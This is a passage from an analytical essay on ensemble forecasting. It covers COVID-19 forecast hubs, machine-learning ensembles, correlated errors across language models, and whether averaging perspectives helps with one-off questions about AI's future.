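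Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found much the same in a year of European forecasts. They scored each model separately for each country and number of weeks ahead. The ensemble beat 91% of these scores for deaths and 83% for cases. Across all four weeks, it beat every available model in eight of the 32 countries for deaths and in three for cases.

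Other evaluations were less favourable. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered ten weeks in late 2020, and its ensembles did well but did not clearly dominate the single models. A review, *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, mentions forecasts of West Nile virus in which a simple historical average beat both the ensemble and most models.

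### From the mean to the median

The US hub first took the mean of the models' quantiles but switched to the median in July 2020. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures briefly showed a large spike in deaths that belonged to earlier weeks. Forecasts made then differed by several orders of magnitude.

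In most weeks the mean and the median had similar scores. But the mean sometimes failed badly, usually when one model gave an extreme forecast, so the median was generally more accurate overall, often by a large margin.

The European hub also started with the mean, then changed to the median in July 2021. Sherratt and colleagues later calculated both ensembles for the whole year, with equal weights and with weights based on past accuracy. The table gives the ensembles' scores relative to the baseline.

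| Forecast | Mean | Median | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For deaths one week ahead, the plain mean was 81% worse than assuming no change, while the median was 39% better. The weighted interval score is convex, so a mean of quantiles cannot score worse than its members' average score. But one absurd forecast can make that average so bad that the mean still scores poorly. Weighting the mean by past accuracy fixed most of the problem, presumably because the models that produced the absurd forecasts had poor records.

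A drawback of the median is that it ignores outlying forecasts even when they are right. Suppose three models forecast 1,000, 1,100 and 2,500 cases, and 2,500 occur. The mean is too low by about 967, which is also the models' average error, while the median is too low by 1,400. Something similar happened in July 2021, when only one model in the US hub predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. Ray and colleagues therefore warn against automatically removing outliers, since sometimes only one or two models have correctly predicted exponential growth. They also found that median ensembles tended to forecast lower numbers than mean ensembles, which made calibration worse for cases, where the forecasts were already too low.

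The hubs' experience supports limiting the influence of extreme verdicts, as cluster thinking does, when most of those verdicts are mistakes. The support is weaker when a perspective is extreme because it is based on something the others have left out.

### Weights based on past accuracy

With new scores every week, the hubs could also give more weight to better models. Ray and colleagues made each model's weight proportional to

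e^(−θ × relative score over the past 12 weeks)

If θ is 0, all models count equally. If θ is 5 and there are only two models, with relative scores of 0.6 and 1, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%. The ensemble used the ten models with the best recent scores, and θ was chosen again each week.

In trials up to April 2021, these weights improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then kept the method unchanged and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The weights still improved forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse.

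Some models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, partly because recent case numbers were an early signal of deaths. Cases had no comparable early signal, and which model was best kept changing. The one model that predicted Delta's rapid growth had by far the best score at the time, but it kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade and had the worst score a few weeks later. The trained ensemble gave it more weight just as its accuracy fell sharply. The same thing happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022. The researchers later calculated which weights would have been best each week and found that one week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's.

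In Europe, ensembles with trained weights did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so limiting the ensemble to the top ten models left some countries with very few forecasts to combine. These mixed results resemble the forecast combination puzzle in economics.

Ray and colleagues also tried capping the weight of any one model. For cases, a cap of 20% or 30% made the trained ensemble much more accurate, mainly near the peaks of waves. A cap of 10%, which gives all ten models equal weight, was too strict. For deaths, caps of 30% or more made little difference because training rarely gave one model that much weight. The US hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022. A capped ensemble is closer to cluster thinking than an equally weighted median is, since models with better records count for more but none can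 dominate. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the researchers tested the caps on forecasts whose outcomes they already knew.

### How many models, and which ones?

Small ensembles capture most of the gain from averaging. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) built ensembles of every size from the models in American COVID-19 and influenza hubs. Every ensemble with more than three models beat the baseline. For influenza hospital admissions, going from four models to seven improved average accuracy by only 2% but reduced the interquartile range of accuracy across ensembles by 56.5%, so the extra models mainly protected against choosing a poor combination of models.

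They then compared two ways of choosing models for an ensemble. Ensembles of the models with the best individual records beat random ensembles of the same size 63% of the time. Ensembles of the models that had performed best together in the past did so 88% of the time. Four models chosen this second way did about as well as the hub's full ensemble. As with human judges, a model's individual accuracy only partly predicts how much it adds to a group.

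Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, ran similar tests with European COVID-19 forecasts for five countries. Again, adding models helped less after the first three or four. Each week they also selected the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, but this gave no consistent improvement over the median of all the models. The two studies are compatible, because beating a random group of the same size is easier than beating the full ensemble.

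Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from diversity either. Ensembles that mixed model types did about as well as those with a single type, and disagreement between members was not clearly related to accuracy. They contrast this with the ambiguity decomposition, but the models that disagreed most may have been less accurate. The decomposition is also for means scored by squared error, while their main results used medians scored by the weighted interval score. Few of their ensembles had a single model type. Their pool also had no near-identical models, so the study can't show what happens when an ensemble contains several copies of one model. They recommend collecting about four to six models and taking the unweighted median.

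### When most models missed the same change

The ensembles were least reliable when case numbers were changing fast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. In the last ensemble forecasts CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead. CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

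Most teams forecast too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts of a clear increase were most common at the peak. Averaging could not cancel these errors, because most of the models shared them. Cramer and colleagues found the same pattern in the ensemble's death forecasts, which tended to be too low during rises and too high during declines.

Combining quantiles can also hide disagreement about where an epidemic is heading. Suppose one model forecasts 1,000 cases and another 2,000, each as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of 1,500 with the same standard deviation, so the combined 95% interval excludes both models' central forecasts. Mixing the two distributions gives the same mean but a standard deviation of about 510. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, the published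 version of the review, explains that averaging quantiles treats differences between models as sampling error and cancels them. A mixture would have been wider when models disagreed, but Ray and colleagues point out that extreme forecasts would also have affected it.

Even so, the ensemble was among the most reliable case forecasts available. Lopez and colleagues found only one model that outperformed it across their measures. That model, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models using weights its team set by hand each week. Its record makes it look better than it should because the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

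Judging models only by their performance at turning points could reward a model that regularly predicts dramatic changes, including when none occur, as Cramer and colleagues note. A more promising approach is to change the models' weights with the phase of the outbreak. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, from July 2026, describes an ensemble that does this and outperforms traditional ensembles. But the outbreaks were simulated and began in populations without immunity. In a real epidemic, forecasters also have to estimate the current phase from incomplete data.

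### Models written by AI

In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers report that AI-written models beat the US hub's ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Their main model had a lower average error than the ensemble in most of the 52 states and other jurisdictions during the 2024/25 season. In a separate three-week test, 14 forecasting strategies beat the ensemble, and 10 of them came from recombining methods.

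The comparison was retrospective, and the researchers named their model "Google Retrospective". The hub's ensemble forecasts were made before anyone knew the outcomes. People who develop a model afterwards can keep changing it until it does well on the season they are studying. They may also benefit from corrected data, which Ray and colleagues say can give a method a substantial advantage over forecasts made in real time. The three-week test included 624 combinations of starting date, number of weeks ahead and place, but only three starting dates, so one good guess about the national trend could have improved many of the forecasts at once. The earlier paper *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* argued that models need testing on future outcomes before anyone can judge their value for policy.

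Even if the AI-written models did as well in real time, that would only show that a better single model can beat an ensemble of weaker ones. To find out whether averaging still helps, researchers would have to add the new models to the hub's ensemble and compare its forecasts with those of the best new model alone.

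## Ensembles in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can train hundreds of models on the same data and score them on thousands of cases with known answers. They can also use the same computing power for one larger model, which lets them compare averaging with a realistic alternative as well as with the ensemble's average member.

### Bagging, random forests and boosting

The most popular ensembles combine decision trees, which classify each case through a series of yes-or-no questions. A large tree can fit its training data closely, but a small change in the data can produce a very different tree, so its main weakness is variance.

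Bagging trains each tree on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and then averages the trees' predictions. Each sample contains about 63% of the original cases, some of them more than once. Averaging reduces variance but leaves any bias that the trees share. Random forests also limit each tree to a random selection of features each time it splits the data. This makes individual trees worse but lowers the correlation between their errors, so averaging removes more of the variance.

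Boosting trains its members one after another, giving more weight to the cases that earlier members got wrong. The members are usually very simple, perhaps decision trees with a single split, so each has a large bias. Their weighted sum can represent patterns that no single member could, so boosting mainly reduces bias. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) describes bagging and boosting as two ways to create disagreement among members by changing each one's training data. But boosting is more like repeatedly correcting one model than combining several independent ones.

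### Deep ensembles

A neural network's predictions depend on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training starts from random weights and improves them step by step. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described a simple way to combine networks, now known as a deep ensemble. They trained the same network several times from different random starts, shuffled the order of the data each time, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They trained every network on all the data because bagging had made their results worse.

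The table shows their results on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The Brier scores are on the original scale from 0 to 2.

| Networks | Photographs misclassified | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 |

Five networks made 14% fewer errors than one, and five more added little.

The researchers also wanted networks to be less confident about unfamiliar data. They trained some on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, for which no answer could be right. Larger ensembles gave less confident predictions, but the members' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

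*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles of ten networks on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. It measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the most accurate on distorted photographs, and the best calibrated when the distortion was severe. Recalibrating a single network on ordinary photographs worked well for mild distortion but not for severe. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the improvement of ensembles of fifty. On heavily rotated or shifted handwritten digits, however, an approximate Bayesian method had better Brier scores than ensembles.

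*Deep Ensembles* (2019), by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, examined why random starts are enough to produce useful differences. They compared networks trained from different starts with networks saved at different points along one training run. Networks from different starts reached quite different solutions, while those from one run often made similar predictions despite having very different weights. Models that differ a lot in their details may therefore add little to an ensemble if their predictions are similar.

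### One larger network

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy. In one test, an ensemble of four copies of a network and one larger network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. The two methods also tended to improve on one small network for the same images. Across images, their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one.

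In further tests, ensembles were about as accurate on changed images as their accuracy on ordinary images would predict, which is also true of single networks. An ensemble did better than its members on changed images, but so did a single network that matched the ensemble on ordinary images. Combining networks of different designs didn't change this result.

Ovadia and colleagues had also tested a larger network, with twice as many filters, the parts that detect visual features. It did no better than the original under moderate or severe distortion. But doubling the filters in every layer only about quadruples the number of weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many weights as one network. Abe and colleagues instead matched their networks to the ensembles by accuracy. The result from Ovadia and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out that a larger or better-designed network could equal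 an ensemble.

Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that, for a fixed memory budget, splitting a large network into several smaller, independently trained ones improved performance if the budget was large enough.

Later theory suggests that the advantage can disappear for very large models. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies models with more parameters than they need to fit their training data perfectly. It proves that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely large model, and that finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. The proof covers random-feature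 models, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of random features. Ordinary neural networks also learn the features themselves, so the result may not apply exactly to them.

### Forcing members to differ

Training networks to disagree can add to the benefit of random starts, but mostly when the networks are small. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested 574 ensembles, adding a reward or a penalty for disagreement during training. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

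The large networks were already right and confident about most images. Nobody knows beforehand which images an ensemble would otherwise get wrong, so training cannot limit disagreement to those images. If four networks each give the correct category a 98% probability, their average is also 98%. Lowering one of them to 60% reduces the average to 88.5%, and the other three cannot make up the difference because none can go above 100%.

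Predictions of a quantity have no such upper limit, so one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that forcing large networks to differ could help when the networks predicted quantities.

Researchers can also get disagreement without making individual networks less accurate, by combining equally accurate networks of different designs. In more than 1,000 ensembles built from 304 trained networks, mixing designs gave slightly better results than combining networks of one design with similar accuracy. But using stronger networks helped far more, even though the strongest ones made very similar predictions. The opposite was true of decision trees, where the best ensembles had weak but very diverse members.

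### How much a vote can gain

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, worked out how much disagreement a majority vote needs. They took the rate at which two randomly chosen members disagree and divided it by the members' average error rate. If this ratio is D and there are K possible answers, voting reduces the error rate by a fraction between

2(K − 1)/K × D − (3K − 4)/K and D

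If members are wrong on 5% of questions and two of them disagree on 2%, D is 0.4, so voting can remove at most 40% of the errors. For yes-or-no questions, the lower limit is D − 1. If members are wrong on 20% of these questions and disagree on 30%, D is 1.5, so voting removes at least half of the errors.

The formula assumes that narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong. More exactly, questions that 30% to 50% of the members get wrong must be at least as common as questions that 50% to 70% get wrong, and the same must hold for any other range centred on 50%. This assumption rules out cases in which the majority vote does worse than the average member. It held in the ensembles that Theisen and colleagues checked.

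Large networks that could classify all their training data correctly usually disagreed too little for combining them to help much. Ensembles of BERT, a language model from 2018, had values of D below 1 on all seven language tasks tested. Random forests gained much more. A tree stops growing once it classifies its training data perfectly, so the trees can't keep getting larger and more alike.

### Combining answers from language models

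A language model usually generates each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. One simple way to use this is to sample many answers and choose the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single answer is probably wrong, but the most common of a hundred is almost certainly right. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common of a hundred will probably be that wrong answer.

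Voting therefore removes random variation but not a model's most persistent mistakes. According to *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), agents built from one model with the same prompt often share systematic errors, and these errors can outweigh the gains from combining the agents.

Different models might make different mistakes. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a question, then passed their answers to further models, which used them to write better ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers with reference answers, their mixture of openly available models scored 65.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

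Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the improvement came from using different models. Instead of merging one answer from each of six models, they merged six answers from the best one, with the same merging model in both cases. The best model scored 53.1% alone, the mixture scored 59.1%, and the six merged answers from the best model scored 65.7%. But their mixture was a simple two-layer one, and 65.7% is barely higher than the 65.1% in the original paper.

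Li and colleagues also used three smaller models, one each for general knowledge, coding and mathematics. The table gives accuracy averaged over three tests, one in each subject. The multi-answer methods used the general-knowledge model to merge six answers.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coding model, one answer | 54.7% |
| Two answers from each model | 58.4% |
| Six answers from the coding model | 59.7% |
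| Best of 13 mixtures | 60.0% |
| Six answers from the best model for each test | 62.7% |

The last figure rose to 63.8% when the best model for each test also merged the answers. That gives the 3.8-point advantage the paper highlights, but it requires knowing which kind of question is coming. Repeated answers from the coding model, which was the best on average, don't require that knowledge, and they did slightly worse than the best mixture. But only two of the 13 mixtures beat the coding model, and the researchers identified those two after seeing the scores. An equal mixture, an obvious choice in advance, did worse than the coding model.

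*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes a method for choosing ensemble members based on both their accuracy and how correlated their errors are. As with human forecasters, less accurate members can make a better group if their errors are more independent.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to build such independence into a system for detecting harmful German social media posts. Its nine voters combine different language models and training methods. Their agreement ranged from 0.825 to 0.142 across four subtasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed least on the subtask where changing the mix of voters affected the score most. That fits the case for variety, but four subtasks is a small sample, and disagreement alone doesn't show how much voting improved accuracy.

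Different models don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), no ensemble significantly outperformed a single GPT-4o model with extra training for the task. That model and a version of Meta's LLaMA had trouble correcting mostly the same kinds of error, with a rank correlation of 0.947 across 54 error types.

### Language models make the same mistakes

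*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using public multiple-choice results from Stanford's HELM project and the AI company Hugging Face.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
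| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but models with no known connection could also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, in the Hugging Face data, for design. They estimate from the HELM results that two models of average accuracy agree on about 60% of the questions both miss, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, which they cite, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

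The questions may explain part of this. Strong models get the easy ones right, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Such agreement could mean that the key is wrong, but if the key is right, a vote among the models could not correct the error.

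*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, but removing them hardly changed the models' average errors, so the answer keys were not the main problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

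Some pairs of models share mistakes much less often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to difficult science questions from four pairs of models. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both made the same mistake between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. This measure differs from Kim and colleagues' because it includes cases where only one model was wrong. A low figure can therefore mean either that the two models make different mistakes or that one of them makes few.

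A majority vote can be well below the best single model in accuracy when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A little of the best model's lead may be luck, because the researchers identified it using the same questions.

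At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 independent random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time if each question had four options. The paper nevertheless takes it as a sign that the group "knows" the answers.

Disagreement can still help to show where models are wrong. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate people's answers, and found that they shared 58% of their error variance. Most of this shared error was the same in every country. If every model overstates support for a policy by ten points in every country, they can agree on the wrong level but still estimate the difference between two countries correctly. Disagreement was therefore a better warning of errors in comparisons than in absolute levels. A randomly chosen invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a randomly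 chosen valid one 87% of the time for comparisons, but only 71% of the time for levels.

### When quality matters more than variety

Stronger models can make a better ensemble even if averaging helps them less. Suppose ten unbiased models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their average has an error variance of 0.37. Ten stronger models, each with a variance of 0.4 and an error correlation of 0.8, have an average with a variance of about 0.33. Averaging removes 63% of the weaker models' variance and only 18% of the stronger models', but the stronger models' average is still more accurate. A single stronger model, with a variance of 0.4, would be slightly less accurate than the weaker models' average.

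Li and colleagues estimated this trade-off for mixtures of language models. They varied the models and the randomness of their answers, and compared the effects of typical differences in quality and diversity. Higher quality and greater diversity both improved the combined answer, but quality had 1.4 to 3.2 times as much effect, depending on the test.

They also added a second model's answers to 30 from one model on the general-knowledge test. A second model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2%, while one about 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%. In a smaller test with the two models of similar accuracy, six answers from one of them scored 71.3% and an even mixture scored 70.7%. Variety is therefore most likely to help when the members are about equally good, but it doesn't always help even then.

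Choosing quality over variety also requires knowing which model is best for each question. Li and colleagues could determine this because they had thousands of questions with known answers. In their experiment with three specialised models, a mixture performed best only when nobody could match the model to the type of question.

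## Whether the evidence carries over to one-off questions about AI

The biggest questions in AI strategy have no scored record. Nobody has yet seen AI systems take over AI research, or a treaty that limits them, so nobody knows what kind of forecaster predicts such things well. To apply the success of combined forecasts here, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. On tasks that researchers have scored, averages beat their typical member.
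2. The reason they do so also holds for a single question.
3. Perspectives on AI do not mostly share their errors.
4. Those perspectives have some skill and no large bias in common.
5. Nobody can identify a better perspective in advance.

It would follow that a person with a one-off question about AI should average several perspectives rather than rely on one.

Weather services, epidemic hubs and forecasting tournaments have supplied good evidence that averaging helps on scored tasks. The argument for extending this to one-off questions about AI can still fail at any later step, because averaging helps little when perspectives make the same mistakes, and following one perspective can be better if someone can tell that it is much more accurate.

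### A single question is enough for the arithmetic

The ambiguity decomposition holds for a single question, so it applies to events that happen only once. It guarantees that the squared error of the mean forecast is no larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. Suppose forecasts based on three perspectives put an AI milestone in 2028, 2034 and 2052, and AI reaches it in 2031. Their squared errors are 9, 9 and 441, which average 153. The mean forecast is 2038, and the average squared distance of the three forecasts from it is 104. The mean's squared error is 49, which equals 153 minus 104.

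The questions in forecasting tournaments were also one-off, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. But each forecaster answered many different questions, so the organisers could learn how accurate each person was, how much weight to give each one and how often people erred together. In the milestone example, someone could calculate the variance of 104 as soon as the three forecasts were in. Without the forecasters' track records, they couldn't tell whether the average squared error was 153, 110 or 2,000. They also couldn't know that two of the three forecasts would miss by only three years while the mean missed by seven.

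A record on other questions can fill this gap only if skill carries over to the new one, and recent work on AI forecasters gives a reason to doubt that it does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran that test about a year earlier. Experts at FRI wouldn't guess whether current systems handle such questions better than an average smart person. Strategic questions are mostly conditional, so a good record on ordinary ones is only partial evidence.

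AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI come from no validated model or method, and that policymakers should not treat them like other quantitative forecasts. Its two authors don't reject forecasting in general, and one of them advises FRI's expert panel on AI. Averaging doesn't answer their objection, because the mean of twenty worthless guesses can be more accurate than the average guess and still be worthless.

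### Counting perspectives

To average perspectives, someone first has to list them, and the result can depend on the list. People who forecast AI have argued about this for years in terms of inside and outside views. An inside view predicts from a detailed picture of how something works. An outside view sets those details aside and predicts from what happened in a reference class of similar cases. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) describes a dispute between the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson prefers categories that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky replies that everyone who takes the outside view seems to pick a different reference class and get a different answer. He also thinks that a single class gives answers that are too precise, such as a claim that the economy will double in between a month and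 a year in the next era of economic growth.

Muehlhauser proposes using many reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything else known about the case. He compares this to a diner choosing a restaurant in a new city based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. If the diner then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, that fact overrides the combined prediction. The method resembles cluster thinking, with an exception for well-understood causes. Diners know from past meals how far to trust reviews and friends, but nobody has a comparable set of past transitions to advanced AI to learn from.

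Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought people were using the authority of forecasting research to justify much looser habits. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists eight things he had heard people call an outside view. They include proper reference classes, trend extrapolation, deferring to a large group, distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction, and "foxy aggregation", which means using several methods and averaging their results with intuitive weights. He also lists things people call inside views, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

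His criticism applies directly to cluster thinking. Many people, he writes, combine some outside views with some inside views, weighting them by intuition, and believe they are following Tetlock, but neither Tetlock's advice nor the tournaments support that procedure. The tournaments do support averaging, but mostly of different people's forecasts, with equal weights or weights based on scores. Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of the methods on his lists, but he wants people to name the one they are using. In the comments, a critic replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a useful term. Another reader defended a looser distinction, in which outside views are based on patterns and inside views on mechanisms.

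His list also shows how easily one piece of evidence can enter an average several times. A person might extrapolate a trend in computing power, consult experts who extrapolated the same trend, and then add a gut feeling formed by reading both. All three perspectives would rest on the same source of information.

Splitting a view into variants also shifts an equally weighted average, as with variants of one economic theory. If one school of thought gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 70%, the average is 40%. The average falls to 25% if the first school divides into three variants with the same 10% estimate, and rises to 55% if the second school divides into three with the same 70% estimate instead.

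One remedy is to average within each school first and then between schools. This works better the more strongly the variants' errors are correlated. Suppose that, of four equally accurate, unbiased perspectives, three are variants of one school and the fourth is unrelated. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the best weights give the school about 52% in total, close to an even split between schools. With a correlation of 0.3 the school should get about 65%, and with no correlation 75%, the same as weighting all four perspectives equally. Researchers can estimate such correlations from scored forecasts, but for long-run questions about AI they have to guess them from how much the perspectives have in common.

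Some perspectives also imply nothing about a given question. A comment on the post *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* points out that people's worldviews are usually local, meaning that they strongly imply a few things and leave most others open. On many questions, therefore, only one worldview strongly implies an answer. If one perspective gives an event a 90% probability and two others imply nothing about it, entering 50% for each of those two lowers the average to 63%, which treats a lack of opinion as evidence against the event. It would be better to leave those two out.

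The people who hold these perspectives also read one another. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many people revising their timelines in response, including the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, and the researcher Paul Christiano. Zvi agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought they should have come earlier, because companies had already published much of the evidence. If the true figure is 1.3, many forecasts that look independent are now wrong for the same reason.

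People disagree widely in public about AI, but their errors may not be independent. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty made up the rest. With this much disagreement, the panel's average should be considerably more accurate than its typical member, but the spread of forecasts doesn't show whether all the experts share an error.

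### What panels expected

In the second half of 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as experts in relevant fields and superforecasters with good records over short periods. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

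| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts about the olympiad could not have corrected the error, because any weighted average of 2.3% and 8.6% lies between them. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse, since an exponent of 2.5, similar to those that worked well for the Good Judgment Project's crowd, turns 8.6% into about 0.3%.

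The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants did not generally underestimate new technology. In both fields the two groups mostly erred in the same direction, and nobody in 2022 could have looked up which direction that would be.

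Over all 38 questions, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts, which is further evidence that combined forecasts beat their typical member. But individuals did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend, either of which anyone could have applied in 2022. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and none that they beat the trend rule. Both rules probably benefited from the mix of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

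The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them.

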